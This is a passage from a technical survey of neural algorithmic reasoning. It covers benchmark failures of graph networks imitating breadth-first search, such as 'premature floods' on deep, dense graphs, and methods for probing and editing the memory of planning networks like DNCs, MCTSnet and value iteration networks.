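$$A_k(i) = \mathrm{update}\big(\{A_{k-1}(j)\}_j\big) .$$

For Bellman–Ford, the answers are the lowest costs found so far. Message passing has the same form, with node states as the answers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, turned this resemblance into a definition. A network with *n* modules aligns with an algorithm if replacing the modules with simple functions $f_1, \dots, f_n$ would make the network carry out the algorithm. The measure of alignment is a number *M* with

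$$n \cdot \max_i C(f_i) \le M ,$$

where $C(f_i)$ is the number of examples a module needs to learn $f_i$ to a given accuracy. A small *M* means good alignment. To imitate Bellman–Ford, a graph network has to learn only one addition and one minimum. An ordinary feedforward network that receives the whole graph at once has to learn the entire loop.

Xu and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, *M* examples are enough to train the whole network. One assumption is that the modules train one after another on correct intermediate results, much like training on hints. Their experiments used ordinary training, and the results followed the same pattern. In a game that amounts to finding a shortest path, only graph networks with at least four rounds of message passing did well. Bellman–Ford needs seven rounds, but four rounds gave 94 percent accuracy and seven gave 95. Xu and colleagues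 explain that four rounds can be enough because a graph network can also imitate a faster variant of Bellman–Ford.

The theorem explains why a graph network needs fewer examples, but it assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, so it doesn't imply that the network will work on graphs a hundred times larger. Many researchers expected alignment to help on larger graphs too, and the survey *Combinatorial optimization and reasoning with graph neural networks* (2021) calls it central to building networks that extrapolate better. In *Graph Neural Networks are Dynamic Programmers*, Dudzik and Veličković (2022) asked whether anyone had really demonstrated the alignment, and used abstract algebra to establish a link between graph networks and dynamic programming that goes well beyond Bellman–Ford. Even when the structures match perfectly, the match only makes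 the right procedure easy to learn, and training can still settle on another procedure that fits the same data.

### Two benchmarks and two baselines

CLRS-30, the benchmark of 30 textbook algorithms, converts every problem into a graph on which each node exchanges messages with every other. Flags mark the edges that exist in the original problem. The computation required grows with the square of the number of nodes, and the default test graphs have only 64 nodes.

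These test graphs are also very shallow. Most are Erdős–Rényi random graphs, in which each pair of nodes gets an edge with a fixed probability, here usually 0.5. In a 64-node graph, the chance that two given nodes share neither an edge nor a neighbour is 0.5 × 0.75⁶², or about one in 110 million. Breadth-first search therefore almost always finishes in two steps.

*SALSA-CLRS* (Minder, Grötschla and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark that handles much larger graphs by sending messages only along real edges. It covers six algorithms, including breadth-first search, depth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm. The training graphs are random graphs of 4 to 16 nodes with just enough edges to stay connected. The test graphs have up to 1,600 nodes and are random graphs, small-world graphs (rings of locally connected nodes with a few edges rewired at random) or Delaunay graphs, which join random points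 in a plane into triangles. For breadth-first search, the network must predict each node's parent, the neighbour from which the search reached it.

Two standard baselines are the graph isomorphism network (GIN) and the Pointer Graph Network (PGN). In simplified notation, their updates are

$$\text{GIN:}\quad h_i \leftarrow \mathrm{GRU}\Big(\Theta\big((1+\epsilon)\,h_i + \max_j h_j\big),\ h_i\Big)$$

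$$\text{PGN:}\quad h_i \leftarrow \sigma\Big(\Theta_1 h_i + \Theta_2 \max_j \Theta_3\big(\Theta_4 h_i + \Theta_5 h_j\big)\Big)$$

where each Θ is a small learned network or matrix, σ sets negative values to zero, and *j* runs over the neighbours. The GRU (gated recurrent unit) learns how much of the old state to keep. GIN pools the neighbours' states as they are, whereas PGN first computes a message for each pair of neighbours, so the message can depend on the node that receives it.

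Minder and colleagues trained each network five times. The table gives average scores on breadth-first search after training with hints, in percent.

| Nodes | GIN, random: nodes right | GIN, random: whole graphs right | PGN, random: nodes right | PGN, random: whole graphs right | PGN, small-world: nodes right | PGN, Delaunay: nodes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.8 | 92.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
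| 80 | 95.3 | 59.4 | 99.8 | 88.1 | 96.1 | 97.5 |
| 160 | 95.1 | 37.8 | 99.6 | 66.3 | 90.8 | 89.4 |
| 800 | 86.9 | 0.9 | 98.7 | 0.2 | 76.4 | 53.2 |
| 1,600 | 86.5 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 0.0 | 80.6 | 40.8 |

PGN's error rate of 1.5 percent at 1,600 nodes means about 24 wrong nodes in each graph. If errors were independent, the chance of a graph without any would be

$$0.985^{1600} \approx 3 \times 10^{-11} .$$

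If errors were independent, a network would need a node accuracy of about 99.96 percent to get half of the graphs completely right. In practice, errors cluster somewhat. At 160 nodes, PGN got 66 percent of graphs completely right, whereas independent errors would give 53 percent.

The relevant score depends on the purpose. Finding a single route of four edges requires only four correct parents, which has a probability of 0.985⁴, or about 94 percent, if errors are independent. The whole-graph score is needed to claim that the network runs breadth-first search, because that algorithm never gets a node wrong.

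GIN's results also varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 27.2 points at 1,600 nodes. Four runs near 99 percent and one near 38 would produce that deviation. Without hints, GIN averaged 98.0 percent with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points.

A node score also needs a baseline. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026), in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*, calculated that always picking the neighbour with the lowest index gets 26 percent of nodes right on 800-node Delaunay graphs and over half on mazes. This makes PGN's 53 percent on the Delaunay graphs less impressive than it looks.

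### Shape as well as size

Depth seems to account for PGN's errors better than the number of nodes does. PGN does better on small-world graphs of 1,600 nodes than on those of 800, and Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi report that breadth-first search takes about 10 recorded steps on the larger graphs and 13 on the smaller ones. Among 1,600-node graphs, PGN scores 98.5 percent on random graphs, where the search takes about 5 steps, and 40.8 percent on Delaunay graphs, where it takes about 23.

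The number of neighbours per node, called the degree, often changes with graph size. In *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022) separated the two by using graphs in which every node has the same degree. When they doubled the number of nodes and kept the degree at 4, the learned depth-first search was entirely correct on only 4 percent of graphs. When they kept the size and doubled the degree, it was entirely correct on 82 percent. Prim's algorithm, which builds a spanning tree, showed the opposite pattern, with 53 percent for larger graphs and 4 percent for denser ones. Breadth-first search stayed above 97 percent in both tests, so it appeared robust to both changes.

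Some high scores depend on the kind of graph in the test set. A network trained to find bridges, which are edges whose removal splits a graph in two, scored over 98 percent on the CLRS-30 test graphs. Most bridges in those graphs lie on chains of nodes attached to one large cluster. Mahdavi and colleagues, who trained the network, then built 1,000 pairs of graphs with two clusters each. In each pair, one graph had a single edge between the clusters, and the other had a second edge as well, so the first edge was no longer a bridge. The network judged both graphs correctly in only seven pairs, while random guessing would get about a quarter of the pairs right.

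They also found that changing the scale of an input can make a network fail even when graph size stays the same. CLRS-30 labels the nodes with evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. A network that ran depth-first search perfectly on 16-node graphs failed on 16-node graphs cut from the first quarter of larger ones, whose labels ran only from 0 to 0.25. Validation scores did not reveal such differences. On the task of finding nodes whose removal splits the graph, every design scored 100 percent on graphs like the training ones, but 69 to 88 percent on larger graphs.

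### Earlier remedies

One remedy is to train without hints. In Mahdavi and colleagues' experiments, removing hints raised the average CLRS-30 score from 51 to 60 percent for a fully connected message-passing network, from 52 to 57 percent for PGN, and from 45 to 50 percent for an attention-based design. When Minder and colleagues tested Dijkstra's algorithm on 1,600-node random graphs, PGN got 84.5 percent of nodes right with hints and 92.2 percent without. But removing hints makes the network harder to inspect, because the hints tie the node states to quantities a person can read.

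Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, kept the hints but used them differently. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, relies on the fact that one step of an algorithm depends on only part of its data. For instance, bubble sort begins by swapping 2 and 1 whether the list is 2, 1, 3 or 2, 1, 5, 3. Hint-ReLIC pairs each training input with a slightly larger one on which the next step is the same. An extra training term pulls together the network's representations of the correct hint in the two inputs and pushes them away from those of wrong hints.

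On CLRS-30, Hint-ReLIC raised the score for heapsort from 32 to 95 percent and for finding strongly connected components from 39 to 77 percent. Part of the heapsort gain came from a separate change, adding a reversed copy of each pointer hint, which reached 49 percent on its own. Hint-ReLIC also beat training without hints on 15 of 17 algorithms. Breadth-first search was one of the exceptions, and its score fell from 99.6 percent in the original network to 99.0 percent.

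Another remedy removes the hidden state that each node carries from step to step. The argument is that an algorithm's next step depends only on its current variables, so a network that passes on the predicted hints needs nothing else. Bohde and colleagues built such a network, ForgetNet, in 2024. In a comparison compiled by Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, its variant G-ForgetNet scored 74 percent on depth-first search and 95 percent on Prim's algorithm, while a standard network scored 48 and 86 and Hint-ReLIC scored 100 and 88. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's own network, which allows only a finite set of states, was the only one with perfect scores throughout.

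All the CLRS-30 comparisons used 64-node graphs and scored each node separately. Tests on graphs that breadth-first search crosses in two steps cannot show whether a remedy prevents errors at step 20.

### Premature floods

In October 2026, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi showed how a network can learn breadth-first search perfectly on shallow graphs and fail on deep ones. Each node in their network has two kinds of memory, a single bit and a hidden state of 128 numbers. The bit, which is the hint for this algorithm, records whether the search has reached the node and stays 1 once it is set. At each step, a GRU updates the hidden state using the node's inputs, the average of its neighbours' states, and the bits of the node and its neighbours. A readout of the new hidden state then determines whether to set the bit.

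The node's own inputs include its degree divided by eight. Breadth-first search needs only the reached bits, not the degree or any hidden state from earlier steps.

They trained this network on 6,000 graphs from the SALSA-CLRS distribution, using 23 random seeds. Of these graphs, 99 percent are at most five edges deep, and none is deeper than eight. For testing, they added two families of deep graphs, mazes and blobs. Mazes are sparse, with an average degree of 2 and depths of up to about 400. Blobs are chains of fully connected 16-node clusters, with two random edges joining each cluster to the next. The largest blobs have 64 clusters and are 77 edges deep on average.

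All 23 networks solved every maze in the two test sets that counted, including the deepest. On the two deepest sets of blobs, 17 networks were perfect. The other 6 all took a number of correct steps, then suddenly marked nodes as reached long before the search could have got there, which Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call a premature flood. These 6 networks had reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs, so no check against the training data could have distinguished them from the other 17.

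An ordinary accuracy test can miss a flood, because every node is eventually marked as reached and some parents are correct by chance. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi therefore measure the exact-timing radius, which is the greatest distance from the start up to which the network marks at least 95 percent of the nodes at each distance at exactly the right step. On the largest blobs, a correct network has a radius of 108, the greatest distance in the set, while the six failing networks had radii between 5 and 25.

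### Locating the fault

Neither depth nor density alone is enough to cause a flood in these networks. The six failing networks were exact on chains of 4-node and 8-node clusters, which are about as deep as the blobs but less dense. Three other experiments changed the memory or inputs of trained networks, but not their weights.

In the reset experiment, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi set all hidden states to zero every four steps and kept the reached bits. This completely repaired five of the six networks and made none worse. The sixth starts to flood by about the fifth step, too early for the reset to help. The reached bits alone are therefore enough to continue the search correctly, and the fault builds up in the hidden states. Because the bits stay correct until the flood starts, an inspector who read only the bits would not see the fault building up.

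The clamping experiment fixed the degree input at a typical value of 1.0 for every node, and all six networks became exact on every test set. In the training data this input averages 0.62, and only 1 percent of nodes exceed 1.38, but in the blobs it is at least 1.88. Conversely, setting the input to 1.9 on a sparse maze made all six networks flood there too. Higher values also made flooding start sooner. On the largest blobs, with the same input at every node, one of the six networks (seed 13) flooded after 48 steps at an input of 1.6, after 16 steps at 1.9, and after 2 steps at 3.0.

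This left two explanations. The hidden state might count steps and trigger the flood at a certain number, or the high input might gradually push it toward values that the readout maps to "reached". The switch experiment tested these by holding the input at 1.0 for the first *k* steps and then restoring the true value. Suppose a network normally floods at step *t*. A counter would keep running during the first *k* steps, so the flood should come at step *t* or right after the switch, whichever is later. If the high input causes a drift, the first *k* steps should have no effect, so the flood should come at step *k* + *t*. The table gives the median results on the largest blobs for *k* = 32.

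| Seed | Exact-timing radius | Nodes marked too early | Normal start of flood | Start after the switch | Predicted by drift | Predicted by counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 92% | 4 | 35 | 36 | 33 |
| 0 | 11 | 81% | 10 | 38 | 42 | 33 |
| 13 | 16 | 74% | 16 | 40 | 48 | 33 |
| 16 | 19 | 55% | 24.5 | 53 | 56.5 | 33 |
| 22 | 24 | 57% | 23 | 50 | 55 | 33 |
| 2 | 25 | 22% | 42 | 70.5 | 74 | 42 |

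No network met the criterion, which was fixed beforehand and combined the results for several values of *k*. Three networks drifted, and three others (seeds 3, 0 and 13) fell between drifting and meeting the criterion. This suggests that typical inputs also move the hidden states of those three, but more slowly.

The drift was visible in nodes the search had not yet reached. At step *t*, a node more than *t* edges from the start has received no information from the search, yet its hidden state keeps changing. In the failing networks, a high degree input made the readout at such nodes rise until it crossed the threshold for "reached". This explains why a flood can cover most of a graph almost at once.

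Training didn't prevent the hidden state from drifting under high inputs because the drift added almost nothing to the training loss. After step five, the search has reached all but 156 of the 61,200 nodes in the training graphs, and only 0.4 percent of nodes have a degree input of 1.5 or more. The degree input also reduced accuracy on shallow graphs. On 800-node random graphs only four edges deep, the networks got 58 percent of parents right on average, and clamping the input raised this to 100 percent.

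### Floods in the benchmark's own networks

To test whether these floods occur only in networks with a degree input, Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also trained three SALSA-CLRS baselines, GIN, PGN and RecGNN, with the benchmark's own code. None of these receives the degree, and all pool over neighbours by taking a maximum, which doesn't grow with the number of neighbours. Among the networks that had learned to time the search correctly on 16-node graphs, 3 of 7 GINs and 1 of 10 PGNs still flooded on the largest blobs, but none of the 8 RecGNNs did.

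These floods work differently. Each of the four networks started flooding at nearly the same step on sparse mazes as on dense blobs. One GIN started at step 18 on both, and another started at step 39. This looks more like counting than drift, but Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not examine these hidden states, so the mechanism is unknown.

The first of these GINs also flooded on 199 of the 200 Delaunay graphs of 1,600 nodes tested from the benchmark itself. Each of the other released test sets includes graphs whose searches are too short to reveal flooding. On random graphs of 1,600 nodes, where the search ends after about five steps, none of the networks marked nodes early, so flooding can't explain why GIN and PGN never get an entire random graph right.

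A correct record of reached nodes did not guarantee correct answers either. These baselines predict parents with a separate decoder, and on the largest blobs most of the predicted parents were wrong even when the timing was exact. RecGNN, which never flooded, got only 48 percent of parents right, and nobody has yet explained this failure.

### Which remedies worked

Besides clamping the degree input, two changes to training removed every failure of the main network. One was to leave that input out, and the other was to add 200 blobs of eight clusters each to the 6,000 training graphs. Adding 2,000 blobs no deeper than the deepest original graphs also removed every flood, while adding 2,000 deep but sparse grids left one network flooding and did not fix the failures on random graphs. The training data lacked density more than depth. But that can't be the full explanation, because training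 on blobs also fixed failures on random graphs with degrees about twice as high as any in the blobs.

Several remedies from earlier research did worse. Standard training adjusts each step using errors from all later steps. With a progressive loss, which starts this adjustment at a random point in the run, 5 of 23 networks still flooded. When networks started from random hidden states, 1 of 23 flooded. Discarding the hidden state at every step, as ForgetNet does, prevented floods in all 23, but these networks predicted only 69 percent of parents correctly on 800-node random graphs.

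Cutting the training signal between steps, so that an error at one step never adjusts an earlier one, also prevented flooding in all 23 networks. But all three of these networks that were probed further flooded once the degree input reached a value between 2.2 and 2.9. The remedy also failed in two variants of the design. In the variant that summed neighbours' states and bits instead of averaging them, and had no degree input, 10 of 23 networks failed on the deep blobs, against 15 with standard training. In the variant that replaced the GRU with a simpler update, all 23 failed under both kinds of training. The floods in this second variant after standard training began at step two or three and survived resets, so they fit neither of the patterns above.

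### What a test should include

Every graph in a test set for learned search should be deep enough to reveal faults that appear late in the search, and some should also be dense. All 23 of the main networks would have passed a test that used only mazes or only the benchmark's 800-node Delaunay graphs. The score should include whole-graph accuracy and the exact-timing radius, which measures how far from the start the search remains correct.

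Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also recommend an audit of every input and every pooled quantity, comparing its values in training with those on larger graphs. The audit has to measure how often each value occurred in training, because the minimum and maximum alone can be misleading. One training node had a degree input of 1.88, about the same as an ordinary blob node, yet two of the six failing networks began to flood at inputs below that. The audit would reveal a problem like the degree input before anyone ran a large graph, but it would miss the floods in GIN and PGN, which can be detected only with deep test graphs. All of this evidence comes from breadth-first search, and nobody has yet run the same tests on Dijkstra's algorithm or depth-first search.

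Finally, the number of seeds limits what a clean result can show. With a true flood rate of 6 in 23, a tester who trained five networks, as Minder and colleagues did, would see no flood at all 22 percent of the time. If none of 23 networks fails, the highest failure rate *p* still compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

$$(1 - p)^{23} = 0.05 ,$$

which gives a rate of 12 percent. Bringing the limit down to 5 percent takes 59 networks without a failure, and 1 percent takes 299.

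## Reading plans and search steps out of memory

A controller can be examined through its memory traffic while it runs. For a differentiable neural computer, an inspector would work in this order:

1. Record the write weightings while the network receives the problem, to learn which row holds which item.
2. Train a probe to turn the contents of a row back into the item.
3. Record the read weightings during the planning phase and plot them on the problem's own graph, to see which connections the network looks up and when.
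4. Train more probes to predict the network's future actions from its memory.
5. Change an entry during a run and check whether behaviour changes as predicted.

Graves and colleagues did some version of the first four in 2016. Only the fifth tests whether the network uses what the inspector decoded, and no one seems to have published such a test on a DNC.

### Following a route through the London Underground

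The most complete example comes from the traversal task. Graves and colleagues recorded a run on a small part of the Underground map and found that the network wrote each connection to its own row. To build the probe, they collected 40,000 write vectors and paired each with the connection the network was receiving at that moment. A connection has an origin, a destination and a line, each a three-digit number, so they trained nine logistic regression classifiers, one per digit.

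They then applied the same probe to the network's lookup keys, so an inspector can read what the network searched for as well as what it retrieved. The route began at Victoria and ran two stops north on the Victoria line, then one stop each on the Central, Northern, Piccadilly, Bakerloo and Central lines. At Oxford Circus, before the last stop, the network emitted a key that decoded as a connection with no destination. The row it retrieved held the whole connection, from Oxford Circus to Tottenham Court Road. One read head did these lookups while the other used the temporal links to step through the instructions in the order they had arrived.

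Another experiment supports the finding that the network stores one connection per row. Graves and colleagues took a DNC trained with 256 rows and varied the number of rows and the number of connections. The number of rows it needed rose in step with the number of connections. A network that stored several connections in each row would have needed fewer rows.

Following a given route involves no search, however, and the evidence about shortest paths is much more limited. Graves and colleagues animated one network's reads, and the animation suggested that the network explored outward from both the start and the destination until the two explorations met. Searching this way would take fewer reads. If every station had three onward connections and no routes rejoined, a search from one end would read 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 connections to cover all routes of four stops, while two searches of two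 stops each would read 24 in total.

An animation is weak evidence for a general procedure, but the idea is easy to test. For each planning step, one could take the connection with the highest read weighting, measure its distance from the start and from the destination, and check whether those distances grow steadily from step to step across several hundred graphs. On graphs with one-way connections, the lookup keys would also be informative, because searching backwards from the destination requires keys that specify a destination but no origin. Even a clear result would cover only part of the search, because reads show which candidates the network retrieved, but the controller compares them.

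### A plan in the block puzzle

The best-known evidence of a stored plan comes from a puzzle that Graves and colleagues called Mini-SHRDLU. Up to six numbered blocks sit in three columns, and a move takes the top block from one column and puts it on another. The network first receives up to ten goals, each named by a letter and with up to six constraints, such as "block 4 left of block 1". Its input also includes the board during this time, but it can't move any blocks. It then receives the letter of one randomly chosen goal and starts to move blocks. Graves and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, without worked solutions.

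Graves and colleagues tested whether the memory already contained the first move when the network stored the goal. In each of 800 episodes, they identified the rows that the read heads accessed when the goal was named, took the contents of those rows from just after the network last wrote to them, and averaged them into one vector. They trained logistic regression classifiers to predict the first five actions from this vector. On held-out episodes, the classifiers predicted the first action with 89 percent accuracy, compared with 17 percent for guessing from how often each action occurred.

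Up to 60 steps could pass between writing and acting. Since nothing indicated which goal would be picked, the network must have stored similar information for most of its goals, not just the one it later pursued. Graves and colleagues concluded that the network had written its decision to memory before acting, and so had learned to make a plan.

The result shows that memory held information about the first move long before play began, but not that the network used it. The same rows also had to hold the constraints, and the board is visible again when play begins, so the network could have computed its first move then. In that case, the decoded action would be a by-product of how the network encodes goals, and erasing it would change nothing.

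It's also unclear whether the stored move came from search. A network that had learned a rule mapping goals and boards directly to first moves could store its output just as early. Planning, in the sense used here, requires comparing sequences of moves, and the probe gives no evidence about whether the network does this.

### Controls for a probe

Action frequencies are a very weak baseline for the 89 percent accuracy. If block 4 is on top of block 1 and the goal requires it to be to the left of block 1, the first move is fairly obvious from the goal and the board. The network had both when it wrote to memory and may have just stored them. A linear classifier could not work out every first move from these inputs, but it could learn the easy regularities. The proper comparison is therefore the same kind of classifier trained on the raw constraints and board, which Graves and colleagues do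 not report. If that classifier reached 80 percent, the memory would have added little, whereas 30 percent would be strong evidence that the network had done some computation before writing.

An untrained network with the same design would be another useful control, since random weights often preserve enough of the input for a probe to succeed. Graves and colleagues chose which memory rows to probe based on later reads, so their probe could not have been run as it stands when the network writes to memory. An inspector who wanted advance warning of an agent's actions would have to choose the rows from the write weightings alone and check that the probe was still accurate.

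A later study of a navigation network includes an unusually good example of a probe with a baseline. In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021), Deac, Veličković and colleagues trained an agent that encodes each position in a maze as a vector, then passes the vectors through a graph network meant to carry out planning. They used linear regression on the vectors to predict each position's true value, which measures how good it is to be there. The regression already explained about 85 percent of the variation before the graph network, and almost all of it afterward ($R^2$ near 1).

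The encoder alone accounts for 85 percent, so finding that figure by probing only the final vectors would not show that the network plans. The evidence for planning is the remaining 15 percentage points, which appear only after messages have passed between neighbouring states.

### How an edit would test use

In the block puzzle, suppose that the probe decodes action *a* and that another move *b* is also legal. The classifier has a weight vector for each action, $q_a$ and $q_b$. Right after the network writes the goal, the inspector changes each relevant row to

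$$M_i \leftarrow M_i + \alpha\,(q_b - q_a) ,$$

with *α* just large enough for the probe to report *b*. If the network uses the stored decision, its first move should switch to *b*. If it works out the move again from the constraints, it should still play *a*.

Separate rows make the controls for this experiment simple. The same edit to the rows of a goal that was not picked should have no effect, and neither should a random change of equal size to the rows of the picked goal. But if constraints and decisions share a row, the edit might damage the goal itself, so the inspector would need to decode the constraints again after the edit and check whether the network still satisfies them.

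Graves and colleagues do not report editing the contents of a DNC's memory. Shamshoum and colleagues changed the memory size and the sharpness of lookups in trained DNCs, but not the memory's contents. The omission is surprising because such edits are easy to make, and researchers have edited plans in a Sokoban-playing network that has no explicit memory.

### Networks built around a search

An inspector has to work out what the rows of a DNC's memory mean. In some other networks, the designers fix the overall procedure and training fills in the details, so parts of the memory have a known meaning from the start.

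One of these is MCTSnet, which Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, based on Monte Carlo tree search. The classical algorithm grows a tree of possible futures. Each simulation walks down the tree to a new position, evaluates it, and passes the result back up. Every position keeps a count *N* of how often the search has tried each action there and a running average *Q* of the results *R*:

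$$Q \leftarrow Q + \frac{1}{N+1}\,(R - Q) .$$

With results of 1, 0 and 1, *Q* ends at 0.67, and anyone can see what that number means. MCTSnet replaces these statistics with a vector *h* of 128 numbers and the averaging rule with a learned update

$$h \leftarrow h + g(\phi)\,f(\phi) ,$$

where *φ* combines the vectors of the position and the one below it with the action and reward between them, *f* is a learned network, and *g* is a learned gate between 0 and 1.

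In MCTSnet, an inspector can directly read the tree, the sequence of simulated moves and the rewards along the way. The network uses a real simulator of the game, so every node is an actual position that can be drawn. The gate is also readable, and a value near 0 means that the update made almost no use of information from the nodes below. The evaluation of each position can't be read directly because it is encoded in a vector of 128 numbers. This matters because MCTSnet chooses its action with another learned network, which takes the root's vector as input. The classical algorithm picks the action it has tried most often, but MCTSnet may choose an action it has tried less often.

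Guez and colleagues also found that MCTSnet did reasonably well when its simulated moves were random. The network can therefore play well without a tidy-looking tree, and the tree's shape may reveal little about why the network chose a move.

The simulations do matter. An identical network, trained as a control with a sham simulator in which no action changed the position and every reward was zero, did the same amount of computation but performed worse. With 25 simulations per move, the network with the working simulator solved 84 percent of Sokoban levels, against about 30 percent for the classical algorithm with a learned evaluation and the same number of simulations. The control shows that looking ahead helps this kind of network in general, but not which simulated line led to a particular move. Finding that out would require altering a node's vector in a trained network.

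Value iteration networks are easier to read. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, started from a standard planning algorithm that repeatedly updates the value *V* of every state *s*:

$$V_{n+1}(s) = \max_a \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\, V_n(s') \Big) .$$

*R* is the reward for taking action *a*, *P* is the probability of ending up in state *s'*, and *γ* is a discount below 1 on later rewards. Suppose reaching a goal ends the task and earns 1, there are no other rewards, and *γ* is 0.9. The value spreads from the goal one step per round, as 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. On a grid, this update takes the form of sliding a small filter over a map, which is a standard neural network operation. Tamar and colleagues therefore built it into a network that learns the rewards and the filters from examples of good routes.

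During planning, the network's memory consists of a reward map and a value map, each with one number per cell, and both can be displayed as images. Tamar and colleagues found that rewards were strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Values increased toward the goal along paths around the obstacles. On 28 by 28 grids, the network reached the goal in 97 percent of cases, compared with 74 and 77 percent for two ordinary networks without the planning part.

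The reward map is not a reliable guide to what the network is trained to achieve. The learned filters are the same in every cell, so the planning part cannot represent that a wall blocks movement. Training instead gave walls a large negative reward. Someone who decoded the map might report that the agent is penalized for entering walls, when in the task it can't enter them. The same caution applies to reading an objective from any planner's memory, since an internal reward can compensate for a faulty model of the world.

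Readable maps help diagnose failures. When *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) repeated the training, the agent often stopped moving because it was trapped in a local minimum of its value function. The agent's behaviour alone would have shown that it was stuck, but not why.

### The price of readable numbers

XLVIN, the maze agent from the probe example, deliberately avoids readable values. Deac and colleagues argue that making a planner express everything as single numbers creates a bottleneck. If the network predicts a reward badly, the algorithm plans with the wrong number and cannot recover. XLVIN instead uses a learned model to predict the states that each action would lead to, arranges them in a tree up to four steps deep, and runs a graph network over their vectors. Deac and colleagues had first trained this graph network to imitate value iteration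 on random graphs, with a decoder that turned its states into values. They then froze the network and discarded the decoder.

An inspector can see the tree and the order of expansion in XLVIN, but the evaluations and imagined states are all vectors, whereas the states in MCTSnet are real game positions. To recover the values, the inspector has to train a new probe. The $R^2$ near 1 indicates that this works well in small mazes, where the true values are known. Deac and colleagues did not edit the vectors, so it is untested whether the agent acts on the decoded direction.

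Readable values can reduce a planner's performance. On a pole-balancing task with ten recorded attempts to learn from, XLVIN scored 199 and a comparable planner with scalar values scored 117. In a separate test, Deac and colleagues added noise to the inputs of XLVIN and exact value iteration. Exact value iteration chose better actions without noise, but XLVIN quickly overtook it as the noise grew.

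These experiments all used little data, which is when predicted rewards are least reliable. Tamar and colleagues got a contrasting result. Their network, trained to plan routes from photographs of Mars, succeeded in 84.8 percent of cases, while an ordinary planner connected to a separate obstacle detector, trained on true obstacle labels, succeeded in 90.3 percent. The readable design can therefore be better when labels for the intermediate quantities are available.

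### Maps extracted from transformers

Another approach is to train a transformer as usual but restrict part of its state to values that can be listed. Dedieu, Lehrach and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* with an agent wandering through a room of 15 by 20 cells. The agent sees only one of four symbols in each cell, so it has to work out its position from its history. At every step, the network replaces its internal vector with the nearest of 1,000 learned codes, then uses that code and the chosen action to predict what comes next.

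After training, Dedieu and colleagues counted how often each action led from one code to another, dropped the rare transitions and drew the rest as a graph, which nearly matched the real room. A network trained to predict only the next symbol can give the same code to two cells with identical neighbours, because the task doesn't require it to distinguish them. They therefore had to train the network to predict three steps ahead, or to predict the next code as well as the next symbol, so that such cells got different codes.

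The extracted graph is as readable as any memory in this section, but Dedieu and colleagues search it with an ordinary path-finding program rather than the network. Only the graph is learned, so there is no learned search to inspect. This arrangement may be safer where it is possible. *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) describes a similar approach, which learns symbolic rules for what each action requires and changes, in a form that off-the-shelf planners accept.

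Dedieu and colleagues wrote that plain transformers do not learn an explicit map that one can query. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, have since found one in a transformer trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. Earlier researchers had reconstructed a map from the routes the model produced, and because that map was a tangle, they concluded that the model had not learned the city's layout. Beckmann and colleagues instead examined the activations, from which they could decode 99.6 percent of the intersections with at least 90 percent accuracy each.

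They also ran the kind of edit missing for the DNC. They changed the taxi's encoded position to an intersection next to its goal and checked whether the next move would reach the goal from there. This worked in at least one situation for 99.3 percent of the intersections they could test. The criterion is lenient, but the result shows that the model acts on the position it encodes. In later experiments that repaired illegal moves, they compared their edits with random ones of the same size.

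The model does not appear to use this map for search. Beckmann and colleagues found one mechanism that favours legal turns at the current intersection and another, a kind of compass, that favours turns toward the goal, but neither compares routes. A detailed map in memory is therefore, by itself, poor evidence of planning, even when edits prove that the network uses the map.

Training also affects whether a model forms a map. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on grids. The model trained on random exploration developed a map-like representation, while the models trained to produce shortest paths relied on the directions of their earlier moves.

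### How reading goes wrong

A decoded row can look much cleaner than the blend of rows the controller received. For the Underground example, Graves and colleagues decoded only the row with the highest read weighting. This loses little if the row has a weight of 0.95. But if the weight is 0.13, as it was for the matching row in the earlier example of an enlarged memory, the probe still returns a clear station name even though 87 percent of the read came from other rows. The block puzzle analysis had a related weakness, since it averaged all rows with a weight above 0.01 equally. An inspector should also decode the blended vector *r* and report how concentrated the weighting was. A probe may also decode a fact that the network has already discarded, because freed rows can hold stale entries, as Csordás and Schmidhuber found.

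A row may also hold more than one fact, though Shamshoum and colleagues only suggest this and have not observed it. A probe like the one for the Underground would miss the extra facts because it always reports exactly one origin, one destination and one line. Low confidence in some of the digits might be the only sign of them. This kind of overlap occurs in the taxi model, which represents 4,516 intersections in a space where 244 dimensions account for 90 percent of the variation. When the signal for the true position weakens, another intersection can become the most active one, which sometimes causes the model to make an illegal turn.

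The hardest case is a result that never enters the memory. The controllers in the graph and puzzle experiments were recurrent, so they could carry a distance or a chosen move in their hidden state. In an experiment on copying sequences, Graves and colleagues used a controller without a hidden state precisely so that it could not store the sequence internally. A copy in the hidden state would also undermine the edit proposed for the block puzzle, because altering the row might not change the network's moves even if it had planned them in advance.

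The equations of the DNC allow a partial check. Its output at each step is

$$y_t = \upsilon_t + W_r\, r_t ,$$

where $\upsilon_t$ comes from the controller and the second term is a fixed linear function of everything the read heads have just retrieved. An inspector can compute both terms and see which of them favours the chosen action. The check is only partial because $\upsilon_t$ may itself depend on earlier reads.

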